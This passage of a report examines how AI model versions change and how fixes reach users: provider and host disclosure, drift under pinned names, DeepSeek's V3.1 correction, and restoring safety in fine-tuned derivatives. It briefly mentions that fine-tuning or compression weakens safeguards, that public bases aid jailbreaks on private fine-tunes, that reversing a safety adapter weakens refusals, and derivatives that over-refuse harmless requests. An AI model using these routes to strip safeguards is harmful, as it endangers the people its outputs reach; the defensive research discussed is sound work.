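The zero in the last row needs explanation. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the model its staff are using today is the one described in a safety report. The report would have to name an exact snapshot, the API would have to return the same name, and the hospital would need some evidence that the name is accurate. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 does not meet the first condition, because it describes "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without matching them to the names the API offers, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07".

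Anthropic goes further in its report on Claude Opus 4.7, which specifies that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some results for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions. But the hospital would still have to take Anthropic's word that its requests go to the same weights, system prompt and classifiers.

Customers might try to check by running their own tests, but contracts can restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms prohibit it expressly, while the other five prohibit using the service to develop or study competing products, which a company could interpret broadly enough to cover benchmarks. Those clauses are probably not aimed at a hospital checking its own tool, so the count may overstate the obstacle for ordinary customers.

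### What the hosts disclose

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts, including Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex AI, on four questions. Six of them got three points and Fireworks AI got two. Most of the missing information was about what a host does to a model before serving it.

One such step is quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits so they use less memory and often run faster, but it can change the model's answers. Of the seven, only Together AI published the precision for each model. It listed OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at a four-bit format, while Groq served the same weights without giving the precision. A customer who switched between these two hosts could therefore see the model behave differently and be unable to tell whether precision was the cause.

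Replicate offered the strongest form of pinning in the study. It identifies each deployed version by a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents that changes whenever they do. Customers can keep using old versions by their hashes, which Abraham and Bucknall treat as proof that fixed versions are technically possible. A hash is better evidence of a fixed version than a manually assigned name, but the customer still relies on the host to run the version that the hash identifies.

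### How far to trust the scores

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The paper gives both three and four as the number of providers that document changes in behaviour by version. Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list during the study, so some of its practices could not be checked directly.

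More importantly, the scores measure disclosure rather than stability, so a company that changes its models every week and documents each change would score higher than one that never changes anything and publishes little. Still, the zeros are probably reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting them.

One proposal is that providers log any change to a deployed model's system prompt, classifiers, routing or tools within a fixed period, and run new safety tests when a change greatly affects the model's behaviour. Providers might object that a public log of classifier changes would help attackers, but one that gave only the date and the component would help them very little, since they can already try a technique to see if it still works.

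### Drift under a pinned name

The missing information matters more if a pinned model's behavior can change. Several researchers reported in 2026 that it does, but the evidence is uneven because a model can give different answers even when nothing has changed.

This ordinary variation can be large. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used two pinned Claude models to judge other models' answers, then repeated the comparisons. On one benchmark, one judge changed 5% of its verdicts and the other changed 15%.

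The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models whose undated names refer to fixed snapshots. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked it about moral dilemmas in June and again in August, varying details such as the order of the options. With reasoning switched off, the effect of option order roughly halved over seven weeks, from 0.176 to 0.091 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible effect. The effect of asking whether the model opposed an action, instead of whether it approved, was 0.273 both times.

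When Huang requested a low level of reasoning, the model wrote some reasoning on 59% of attempts in June and none in August. It also began to refuse two dilemmas about animals that it had previously answered. Huang found no notice of any change and could not identify the cause. A new safety filter or a different rule for when to reason could explain parts of this without any change to the weights. One measure stayed the same, so anyone who monitors a model with a single score could miss changes like these.

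Facchini covered a longer period, sending gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and again a year later. In each request, the model acted as an investor and decided how much money to give a startup. Only the founder's name and university changed between requests. In both years the model gave more to founders from elite universities, but the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. In the first year it also gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than those with white American names, but this gap had disappeared in the second.

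These numbers are less decisive than they look. The study used only 36 founder names, and when Facchini treated the names as the units of analysis, no single effect had changed significantly, although the nine effects taken together had (p = 0.005). A repeat five weeks after the second round found no detectable change, so the shift over the year is less likely to be due to chance. But in 2025 Facchini's software did not record which model the API reported using, so the identity of the earlier model can only be inferred from the code that made the requests.

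The most dramatic result is less convincing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a judge in an experiment on AI agents that adapt to feedback. One measure of the judge's influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper treats a silent update as the only plausible explanation. But a small change in the format of the answers could also produce all zeros, if the program that reads them stopped recognising them. In that case the model's output would have changed, but perhaps not its judgment.

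Together, these studies make it likely that a model's behaviour sometimes changes under a pinned name, but they do not show how often. Researchers who repeat a test and get the same result have less reason to publish it. Some of Huang's repeats were also very stable, with 97.5% to 98.8% agreement between Claude's answers to identical prompts two to four weeks apart.

### Speed against control

For someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails, central delivery has almost no drawbacks. They get repairs without knowing anything was wrong, and if an update makes the answers worse, the provider can reverse it for them. They could not have tested the update themselves and probably would not have wanted to.

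A business that has built the model into its product gives up more. With an alias, it gets new weights quickly, but its own software may stop working with them. With a snapshot, it can choose when to change weights, but it keeps known faults until then and still cannot choose when the classifiers change. That restriction is justified because attackers could otherwise keep using an old classifier that they knew how to beat.

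The loss is greatest for people who have to prove something about the model to others. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI tools they use in hiring, and they can rely on the result for up to a year. Facchini points out that the model may change during that year without the employer doing anything. The audit might still be roughly right, as it would have been about elite universities, but the employer cannot know without a new one.

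Most of this loss comes from the lack of disclosure, not from central control. Anthropic could change Fable 5 for everyone and still announce the date and the likely side effect. If providers did this for every change that noticeably affects answers, customers would know when to test again. Until then, customers who depend on stable behaviour can regularly run a fixed set of test requests, several times each, much as Huang recommends to researchers. They should also record the date with every result, because the model's name alone does not identify which version produced it.

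## Delivering a fix to published weights

The developer of an open-weight model delivers a fix by uploading corrected files. Nothing changes on anyone else's machine until its operator hears about the fix, downloads it, tests it and replaces the old version. Many operators never start this process, and those who do can stop at any step.

The Chinese company DeepSeek sells access to its models and also publishes their weights. When it corrects a model, it releases the same fix by both routes.

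### One fix by two routes

In August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Users reported that it sometimes mixed Chinese and English in its answers and occasionally produced stray characters. On 22 September DeepSeek released a corrected version, V3.1-Terminus, which made both faults rarer and worked better as a coding and search agent. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1 Terminus model with improved stability* (2025) reports that the new version was available through DeepSeek's app, website and API, and that anyone could download it from Hugging Face or ModelScope, a similar Chinese site.

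API customers did not have to do anything, because they requested the model as "deepseek-chat" or "deepseek-reasoner" and DeepSeek pointed both aliases at Terminus. DeepSeek's *Change Log* shows that the company moved both aliases to an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, only seven days later. It moved them to V3.2 in December and to V4-Flash the following April, when it announced that it would discontinue both aliases in July 2026.

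Someone who downloaded V3.1 in August 2025 and hasn't replaced it still has a model that mixes languages. Users who downloaded Terminus can keep it indefinitely, even though DeepSeek served it under the hosted model name for only a week. Users could not get the language fix on its own, because DeepSeek had combined it with the changes to the agents.

Other DeepSeek releases mixed repairs and improvements in the same way. V3-0324, from March 2025, fixed problems with function calling, the format a model uses to send instructions to another program. DeepSeek reported that R1-0528, the May update to its reasoning model, hallucinated less and scored much higher on maths and coding tests.

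### A new revision or a new repository

Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, a folder whose history is recorded by the version-control program Git. Each saved set of changes is a commit, identified by a 40-character hash. A branch is a name for a line of commits, and it moves forward when someone adds a new one. The usual branch is "main". A tag, such as "v1.0", marks a particular commit.

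Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains that its download program fetches the latest version on "main" unless the user specifies another revision, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Only a hash always refers to the same files, because the repository's owner can add commits to a branch or move a tag to another commit.

The program also keeps earlier downloads. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the program creates a folder for each commit the user has downloaded and records which commit "main" referred to at the last download. The folders contain links to the files, so two revisions can share any file that hasn't changed. A new revision that corrects only the chat template therefore takes up almost no extra space, and the user can return to the old revision by giving its commit hash.

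Self-hosters can therefore be using an alias without realising it. If their software loads a model by name and the owner corrects the template on "main", the software may fetch the new template the next time it checks. The correction is usually welcome, but it can break a program adapted to the old template. Some repositories also contain program code. The loading instructions on DeepSeek's page for Terminus allow such code to run, so a user who follows them without pinning a commit accepts any code that DeepSeek adds later.

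Developers usually publish corrected weights in a separate repository. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises putting different weights in separate repositories, partly so that each model has its own address and download count, and its *Models Frequently Asked Questions* describes one checkpoint per repository as the convention. DeepSeek followed this convention, so Terminus has its own address and the old address still leads to V3.1.

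A user who loads V3.1 by name may therefore receive a corrected template automatically, but not the corrected weights. This means that a company that has tested V3.1 will not be switched to Terminus unexpectedly, but also that users don't get the most substantial repairs by default.

### Hearing about the fix

According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a model's owner can add a "new_version" field to the old model's card, the file that describes the model. The old model's page then displays a link to the new model. If that model also has a successor, the link leads to the latest one in the chain.

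The field is optional. In *Optional*, Aarsen, a Hugging Face employee, proposed it to one developer and mentioned that some people prefer not to have the button. The developer accepted. In *Expose metadata link to next version of the model*, davanstrien, another Hugging Face employee, suggested linking an older Mistral 7B model to version 0.3, and Mistral AI also accepted.

DeepSeek's card for V3.1 compares the model with its predecessors but does not mention Terminus. DEV.co's *DeepSeek-V3.1*, a directory entry from July 2026, dates the repository's last change to 5 September 2025, 17 days before Terminus came out. If that is correct, DeepSeek had not added the successor field by July 2026, because adding it would have changed the repository.

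Even when the field is filled in, it links to a newer model without indicating whether the old one has a dangerous fault or is merely less capable. The chain of links can also lead users past the repair they need. If DeepSeek linked V3.1 to Terminus and Terminus to V3.2, a user who wanted V3.1 with fewer stray characters would see a link to V3.2, a different model, instead of Terminus. Because the link appears on a web page, an operator whose software downloads the model by name may never see it.

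Developers sometimes publish updated weights before explaining what changed. Jiang (2025) reports in *DeepSeek quietly updates R1 AI model amid anticipation for next-gen tech* that R1-0528 went live on Hugging Face without documentation or an announcement. DeepSeek described it as a minor update. Self-hosters who downloaded the new weights right away did so without an account of what DeepSeek had corrected.

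A developer could do better by asking for contact details before allowing downloads. Hugging Face supports gated access, which requires users to meet conditions first. The developer would then have a list of people to warn, but it would leave out anyone who later got a copy from someone else. Some users also choose open weights because they don't want to register with anyone.

### Downloading, testing and replacing

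A self-hoster who wants Terminus has to download roughly 670 GB of weights, at about one byte per parameter. The download takes about an hour and a half at a steady gigabit per second, or 15 hours at 100 megabits per second. Keeping V3.1 as a fallback doubles the disk space needed, because Hugging Face's cache stores each repository's files separately.

The self-hoster then has to find out whether the new version is better for their own work. DeepSeek published these scores for the two versions, among others:

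| Test | V3.1 | Terminus |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-bench (tasks on a command line) | 31.3 | 36.7 |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 30.0 | 38.5 |
| BrowseComp-zh (the same in Chinese) | 49.2 | 45.0 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 2091 | 2046 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 15.9 | 21.7 |

Most scores rose, but a company whose product searches the Chinese web might reasonably hesitate to update. Some of the differences could be due to chance. DeepSeek said that the update had made mixed language and abnormal characters, the fault it was meant to correct, less common, but did not say how common they were before or after. A self-hoster who cares about them has to count them in both versions.

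Replacing the weights may not be enough. DeepSeek also changed the search agent's template and tools, so someone who kept the old ones would not be running the system that produced the new scores. The Terminus model card refers readers to V3.1's repository for the other templates, so a careful operator needs files from both repositories.

R1-0528 required more adaptation. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3*, it accepted system prompts and no longer needed a special marker to make it reason. It also used an average of 23,000 tokens per question on a maths test, compared with 12,000 for the original. A self-hoster whose machines were already at capacity with questions like these could answer only about half as many after the update. In scores listed by NVIDIA, the model fell from 30.1 to 27.8 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual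 questions, even though the release was supposed to reduce hallucination. SimpleQA measures only one kind of hallucination.

To switch without interrupting the service, the operator has to load the new version on spare machines before redirecting requests. A small organisation with a single server will probably have to stop the old model before loading the new one. If it kept the old files, though, it can easily roll back without anyone's permission.

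DeepSeek also released Terminus with a known fault of its own. Models stored in 8-bit numbers use scale factors to represent values outside the narrow range that 8 bits allow. DeepSeek's format, UE8M0, requires each scale factor to be a power of two, and DeepSeek tells users in the V3.1 model card to make sure that their weights follow it. One group of tables in Terminus's attention layers doesn't follow the format. DeepSeek disclosed this and promised to correct it in "future model releases" instead of replacing the file. It could presumably work around the problem in its own serving software, but self-hosters whose software was written for the format had to find their own workaround or wait for another model.

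### Fixes from outsiders

Self-hosters can sometimes get a fix without waiting for the developer. Anyone can propose a change to a Hugging Face repository through a pull request, which the owner can accept or ignore. The successor link on Mistral's page was added this way. Users can also give a pull request's number as the revision to download it before the owner accepts it. They get an outsider's correction at once, but they run files that the developer may not have checked.

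If the owner doesn't respond, the outsider can publish a corrected copy where the licence permits it, as DeepSeek's MIT licence does. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of popular models, has corrected chat templates and tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens) in several developers' releases. Outsiders can repair these files more easily than weights because the files are small and readable, so an expert can see that a marker is wrong and test the replacement. Repairing weights requires training and much more testing.

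When a fix is published as a separate copy, people who use the original don't get it, and people who use the copy may miss later changes to the original. This happens even with documentation. DeepSeek's card for V3.1 now specifies that the model's number format applies to both the weights and the values computed from them, and links to the relevant code. The cards for Unsloth's compressed version, *DeepSeek-V3.1-GGUF*, and Replicate's *DeepSeek-V3.1* have a shorter sentence without those details, presumably because both were copied before DeepSeek expanded the original. Corrected weights are likewise unlikely to reach copies unless someone deliberately updates them.

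### Hosts as a partly central channel

Each host decides whether and when to pass a fix on to its customers. NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-v3.1-terminus* gives 6 October 2025 as the date NVIDIA released Terminus on its service, two weeks after DeepSeek did. In June 2026 Google Cloud's *DeepSeek-V3.1* still listed a single version of its hosted V3.1, dated 28 August 2025, so its customers were presumably still getting the uncorrected weights nine months after the fix. Replicate was also still offering V3.1 in August 2026.

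Other hosts move their customers automatically. Abraham and Bucknall report that Groq sends requests for older Llama names to newer variants, much as DeepSeek does with its own aliases. These customers get the advantages and disadvantages of a closed model's alias, but if they dislike the new version, they can look for another host that still runs the old one or download the old one themselves.

Hosts have defensible reasons for leaving V3.1 in place. Customers may have tested their products with it, and replacing it with Terminus without notice would be the kind of silent update that people complain about in closed models. Hosts would do better to offer both versions and tell customers using V3.1 that a correction exists.

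### Asking users to update through the licence

A developer can also make updating a condition of use. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. The MIT licence on DeepSeek's models has no such requirement.

A developer could hardly enforce this against self-hosters it cannot identify. The obligation is also vague, since it is unclear whether V3.2, which came after Terminus, was the latest version of the same model. "Reasonable efforts" would probably excuse users with a good reason not to update, such as a researcher who needs the old weights to repeat an experiment or a company whose tests show that the new version is worse at the company's task.

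Such a clause might have more effect on hosts, which advertise which models they run, employ lawyers and serve many people with each copy. A duty to replace, within a fixed period, any version the developer has declared unsafe would be easier to understand and check than a general duty to keep up with new releases.

### How often developers correct their models

The largest study of upkeep on Hugging Face is *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023). It covered more than 380,000 models, but its data are from November 2023, before the release of almost every model discussed here. It found that 71% of the models had fewer than five commits. A language model classified about 2.8 million commits by their messages and labelled only 2.46% as purely corrective.

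They also sorted the models into two groups by the number and frequency of commits, the gaps between them, the number of contributors and the share of closed discussions. The low-maintenance group contained 83.5% of the models. These averaged three commits each, compared with almost 29 in the other group.

This looks like widespread neglect, but commits are a weak measure of maintenance, for several reasons:

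- Some programs save a commit after every step of training, which makes a model look busy when nobody is repairing it. One repository had 97,237 commits.
- Half of the intervals between commits were 27 minutes or shorter, so much of the recorded activity probably came from people finishing an upload.
- A corrective commit can be trivial. One of the examples in the study fixes a typing error.
- A real repair can look routine. The study counted messages such as "update pytorch_model.bin" as general improvements, but that file contains the weights, and the new ones may have corrected a serious fault.
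- A developer who puts corrected weights in a new repository adds no commits to the old one. By this measure, Terminus would not count as maintenance of V3.1 at all.

Castaño and colleagues instructed the algorithm to form two groups, so the 83.5% labelled "low maintenance" were less active than the other group, but not necessarily below any standard of adequate care.

Most of the neglected models also had few users. Models in the high-maintenance group averaged 11,390 downloads, against 241 in the low-maintenance group. If these averages cover every model, multiplying them by group size puts about 90% of all downloads in the high-maintenance group. Many low-maintenance models were probably student exercises and abandoned experiments that nobody needed to maintain. But popularity does not guarantee prompt repairs, since even in the high-maintenance group the longest period without a commit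 averaged 171 days.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas et al., 2024), suggests that few developers mark versions clearly. It covered over 200,000 commits from more than 50,000 models but only about 1,200 releases (versions marked with a tag or similar label on Hugging Face), or about one release for every 40 models. Users who want to pin a version will usually have to copy a commit hash, and they cannot expect a version number or release notes to explain what changed.

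Studies of commits also measure only what developers publish. Finding out whether a repair helped anyone would require data on how many operators installed it, and nobody collects that data.

### How long old versions stay in use

Download counts give a rough indication of how widely a fix is adopted. In late July 2026, ten months after its release, Terminus had been downloaded 12,670 times in the previous month. In early September, the uncorrected V3.1 had a monthly count of 229,363, about 18 times as many, according to DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face. The counts come from different months, but DEV.co's July figure for V3.1 was even higher, at 279,200.

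Almost a year after DeepSeek published the repair, machines were still downloading the uncorrected version in large numbers, and at least some of their operators probably did not know that Terminus existed. The download counts do not show that 18 times as many people use V3.1, because an automated system may download the same model every time it starts, while a host can download it once and serve thousands of customers. Many people who wanted something better than V3.1 had also probably gone straight to V3.2 or V4.

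A simple calculation shows what might happen to the copies already in use. The numbers here are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that half of the remaining users update every 60 days, apart from a share *a* who never do. After *t* days, the proportion still running the old version is

$$S(t) = a + (1-a)\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{t/60}$$

| Days after the fix | If everyone updates eventually | If 20% never update |
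|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 60% |
| 180 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 365 | 1.5% | 21% |

Even if everyone updates eventually, one user in eight is still running the faulty weights after 180 days. Among users of a hosted alias, that share falls to zero as soon as the provider points the alias to the fixed model.

Better notices would mainly help people willing to update. If half of the remaining willing users updated every 30 days instead of every 60, the share on the old version after 180 days would fall from 12.5% to 1.6% in the first column, but only from 30% to about 21% in the second. Some of the people who never update have forgotten that the model is running. Others have tested the new version and prefer the old one. If the fault is a weak safeguard, some people also want the model to comply with harmful requests, and no notice will persuade them to replace it.

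The calculation counts operators equally, although a large host may handle more requests than all the self-hosters combined. Suppose that hosts handle 90% of requests and self-hosters who follow the second column handle the other 10%. If every host has installed the fix by day 180, only 3% of all requests still reach the old version. If hosts with a third of the hosted traffic are still running the old version, that share is 33%. For a model too large for most people to run themselves, persuading one reluctant host could therefore protect more users than reaching every self-hoster.

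## Carrying a fix over to fine-tuned and compressed versions

Even if every host and self-hoster installed a corrected checkpoint, derivatives of the old one would still have the fault. A derivative is a separate file, usually in another author's repository, so the developer's uploads don't change it. The small company that fine-tuned Kimi K2.7 on its own records, for example, would have to notice Moonshot's new checkpoint and find a way to apply the fix to its own model.

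### What derivatives inherit and what they lose

A fine-tuned model still resembles its base internally, so it probably shares many of the base's faults. *One Leak Away* (2025) hypothesizes that this resemblance lets an attacker use a public base to prepare jailbreaks for private models fine-tuned from it. Warnings about a fault don't spread as readily as the fault itself. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found that warnings about unsafe files stay attached to the original model while models derived from it spread.

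A derivative may also have lost safeguards that worked in the base model. According to joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards, just as fine-tuning can, while its performance on ordinary tasks stays intact. The maker of a derivative may therefore not notice the problem.

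The size of the loss varies widely. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public derivatives of two small models with the official instruction-tuned versions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Llama-3.2-1B group scored 4.9 points lower on resisting harmful requests and 4.8 points lower on refusing to help with cyberattacks. But one of the group's eight members was Meta's pretrained model, which never had the safety training. Without it, the losses shrink to 3.1 and 0.6 points. One derivative lost 14.2 points on harmful requests and another gained 6.2.

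The four Qwen3-1.7B derivatives were slightly safer than their base on average, but they accepted far fewer harmless requests (26%, compared with 46% for the base). So a derivative can refuse too few harmful requests or too many harmless ones, and its maker has to test it to find out which problem needs fixing.

### Fine-tuning again

The most thorough option is to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base model, which requires the original training data and settings, plus computing time. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) used about 15,000 examples and 30,000 training steps on four data-centre processors to improve Llama 3.0 8B in a single language. A company can probably do that once, but perhaps not for every new checkpoint.

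People who downloaded someone else's derivative model usually don't have the data used to make it, and sometimes nobody has kept that data. *Heirloom* (2026) considers phones that train a small adapter on the user's own labelled history, and looks for a way to move the adapter to a new base model without storing those labels.

Repeating the fine-tuning can also undo the repair. If fine-tuning weakened the old base model's safeguards, it may well weaken the new model's too, so the maker has to retest for the original fault afterwards.

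### Adding the difference

A cheaper option is to work out how the developer changed the base and make the same change to the derivative:

$$D_{\text{new}} = D + (B_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{old}})$$

*D* is the derivative, *B*_old is the base it came from, and *B*_new is the corrected base. The calculation treats each weight separately. Here it is for three made-up weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
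|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Corrected base | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0.90 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Derivative | 0.62 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Updated derivative | 0.62 | −0.35 | 0.80 |

The updated derivative keeps the fine-tuning's change to weight 1 and gains the fix's change to weight 2, since neither weight was changed by both. The fine-tuning and the fix changed weight 3 by the same amount in opposite directions, so the changes cancel and the weight returns to its value in the old base. Whether this method works on a real model, which has billions of weights, depends on how much of this interference the model can tolerate.

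The same sum can be written as *B*_new + (*D* − *B*_old), which adds the fine-tuning's changes to the corrected base. If the derivative is a low-rank adapter stored in its own file, *D* − *B*_old is the adapter, and loading it on the corrected base performs the addition. *ReLoRA* (2026) cautions that this may miss interactions between the adapter and the changes to the base. It proposes a short retraining that starts from the old adapter and the difference between the bases.

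Lin and colleagues tested the sum on whole new versions. They took the changes that turned Llama 3.0 8B into Meta's instruction-following model and added them to Llama 3.1 8B. Their headline result is a gain of 10.7 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but that is relative to a Llama 3.1 with no instruction training at all. Someone who already has a derivative would want to compare it with the same derivative before the update:

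| Test | Derivative (Llama 3.0 Instruct) | After adding the difference | Meta's retrained version (Llama 3.1 Instruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.1 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 28.8 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| GPQA | 31.5 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| MMLU | 64.9 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 76.6 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

The update changed little apart from instruction following. The two base models had scored within two points of each other on every test, so there was little improvement to carry over. Most of Meta's gains presumably came from its new fine-tuning. More usefully for maintenance, the derivative kept its abilities. A version of Llama 3.0 fine-tuned on Turkish scored 43.2 on a Turkish knowledge test both before and after the update, while Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 27.7.

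These tests measured ability, so they don't show whether a safety repair would survive the transfer. The nearest evidence comes from RESTA, an earlier method that Han and Takahashi ran for comparison. They trained a copy of the official Llama-3.2-1B to be unsafe, subtracted its weights from those of the official version, and added half of the difference to the eight models in the Llama group. Resistance to harmful requests rose by 5.9 points, and the models also accepted slightly more harmless requests. *LSSF* (2026) uses a similar difference and notes that making a model unsafe takes much less training than making it safe, so the method needs little training. *EnchTable* (2025) describes plain addition as unstable and poor at generalising, and trains the unsafe copy under constraints to get a cleaner difference.

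### When the sum fails

The addition fails when the two bases are too far apart. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, fine-tuned each on maths problems and moved the resulting changes between them. Between the last two checkpoints, 6,000 training steps apart, this worked as well as fine-tuning directly (77.1% against 75.5% on GSM8K). Moving the changes from the earliest checkpoint to the last lowered the last checkpoint's score from 65.5%, without fine-tuning, to 19.6%.

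They explain this by whether all the models on a straight line between two sets of weights also work well. If they do, changes made at one end tend to work at the other. A narrow repair should move the weights much less than months of pretraining would, so distance is probably not the main obstacle for a small fix. Distance could be the main obstacle for a release like Terminus, which combined a repair with other improvements.

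The weights can't be added or subtracted one by one if the new base has tables of a different size, which can happen when an upgrade changes the number of layers or the vocabulary. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), which also transfers fine-tuning without retraining, suggests removing or duplicating layers until the two models match, but that is a much bigger intervention than a subtraction.

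The maker also has to know which checkpoint the derivative came from, because subtracting the wrong one adds unrelated changes to every weight. If the derivative is an equal merge of two models and only one has a corrected version, the maker should add half the difference, because that parent's weights were halved in the merge.

### A patch taken from the base

Han and Takahashi's own method, the Safety Direction Adapter, needs neither training nor the derivative's data. It starts from the official version of the base, on the assumption that its safeguards still work:

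1. Run the official version on about 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. At each layer, record the list of numbers the model has computed by the end of the prompt.
2. At each layer, average the lists for the harmful prompts and subtract the average for the harmless ones. The result is roughly the direction in which the model's internal state shifts when it meets a request it should refuse. Scale it to length 1 and call it *v*.
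3. For each table of weights *W* that writes into this internal state, calculate a correction:

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W)$$

The part in brackets gives how much of the table's output points along *v*. Multiplying by *v* again turns that into a table the same size as *W*. λ sets the strength and is 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the larger ones. If the output of a table in the base is 0.50 along *v*, a λ of 0.2 raises it to 0.60. A derivative gets about the same increase of 0.10, added to its own table's output.

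Each patch is a rank-1 adapter, so the file is small and an operator can load or remove it. Producing a patch took one or two minutes on a single processor, and the same patch fits every derivative with the same base and architecture. The learned prefix described earlier, by contrast, has to be trained separately for each model.

Han and Takahashi tested the patch on the two small groups and on four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. They used 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks, about 60% to derive the patch and the rest to score it. The table gives the average change in points, where a plus is always an improvement:

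| Base | Models patched | Resists harmful requests | Refuses cyberattack help | Accepts harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The patch made all four groups safer, and the small Llama models scored higher than the official version on harmful requests (59.3 against 55.8). All four groups also refused more harmless requests. For the largest models, these extra refusals and the loss of ability slightly outweighed the safety gains when the four scores counted equally.

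The zero for lost ability in the first row means little because the unpatched models had hardly any ability to lose. They averaged 7.3 out of 100 on knowledge and reasoning, which is lower than they would have averaged by guessing on MMLU and failing every question in the other test.

RESTA did as well overall as the patch on the small Llama models. It improved safety less but did not increase wrongful refusals. A third method, SafetyLock, adjusts the model's internal state while it answers. It gained 5.8 points on harmful requests but lost 13.8 on harmless ones.

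### Reasons for caution

The averages hide the fact that three of the eight Llama models got worse overall with the patch. One of them, Vikhr-Instruct, was already safer than the official version before the patch. When Han and Takahashi derived the patch again with everyday instructions as the harmless prompts, Vikhr-Instruct's overall change went from −1.8 points to +0.5. Some of the original harmless prompts sounded dangerous, so subtracting them may have pushed the model away from answering such requests.

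The scoring is also noisy. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of answers. With a single judge, a measured safety gain could become a measured loss. One derivative whose maker had removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the official version, so either the removal hardly worked or the tests measure refusal only crudely. Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of the changes as only indicative.

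Han and Takahashi did not test the patch against attacks designed to beat it. They leave to later research three well-known automated attacks (GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN), which keep searching for a wording that works. The prompts used to score the patch came from the same benchmarks as the ones used to shape it, so even ordinary requests of an unfamiliar kind are untested. Anyone who has the adapter can also reverse its sign to weaken refusals, so Han and Takahashi plan to release the adapters in stages.

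Researchers disagree about whether one refusal direction can work for every derivative. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) writes the base model's refusal direction into the weights in a similar way and reports substantial gains across several fine-tuned models. This may work because the ability to refuse survives fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) mapped how Llama-3 8B's errors change as its weights change, and found that fine-tuning altered this map by 20% for general text but only 1.5% for harmful content.

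*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), however, argues that no single fixed direction can repair an arbitrary adapter. Its method calculates a separate correction for each adapter, which lowered the average attack success rate from about 70% to about 13% while keeping about 88% of the adapters' knowledge. Han and Takahashi's measurements partly support this view. Among their small Llama models, the similarity between a derivative's refusal direction and the base model's ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, where 1 means identical. But low similarity did not reliably predict a poor result. For now, the best policy is probably to try the shared patch and test each derivative with and without it.

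All of these methods restore a general tendency to refuse, which is different from carrying over a particular fix. If Moonshot taught Kimi to resist one new jailbreak, a direction averaged over thousands of ordinary harmful prompts might not capture that resistance. A classifier in front of the derivative could block the jailbreak regardless of the model's weights, and guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA recommends keeping such filters because new weights may arrive too late.

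### Compressing again

A compressed version is usually the easiest derivative to update. Its maker can download the corrected checkpoint and run the same compression program on it, which requires no private data and far less computation than training. However, someone still has to do this and publish the result.

Adding the difference directly to the compressed file works badly, because compression rounds the weights. Suppose a format can store only multiples of 0.1. The old weight 0.52 becomes 0.5, and if the fix raises it to 0.54, the new weight also becomes 0.5. A repair of many small changes could partly disappear this way. Compressing the corrected checkpoint instead doesn't entirely prevent this, since the program rounds the new weights too. The maker should therefore test the compressed version for the original fault.

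If a model is both fine-tuned and compressed, its maker should repair the full-precision version and then compress the repaired version. Someone who has only the compressed file may have to settle for an attached patch or a filter.

### Fine-tuned models at closed providers

A closed provider that offers fine-tuning holds both the base model and the customer's version, so it could use any of these methods without asking anyone for a file. Providers do not promise to do this in their published policies. When a provider retires a base model, it eventually retires the customer's model too, and the customer has to build a replacement.

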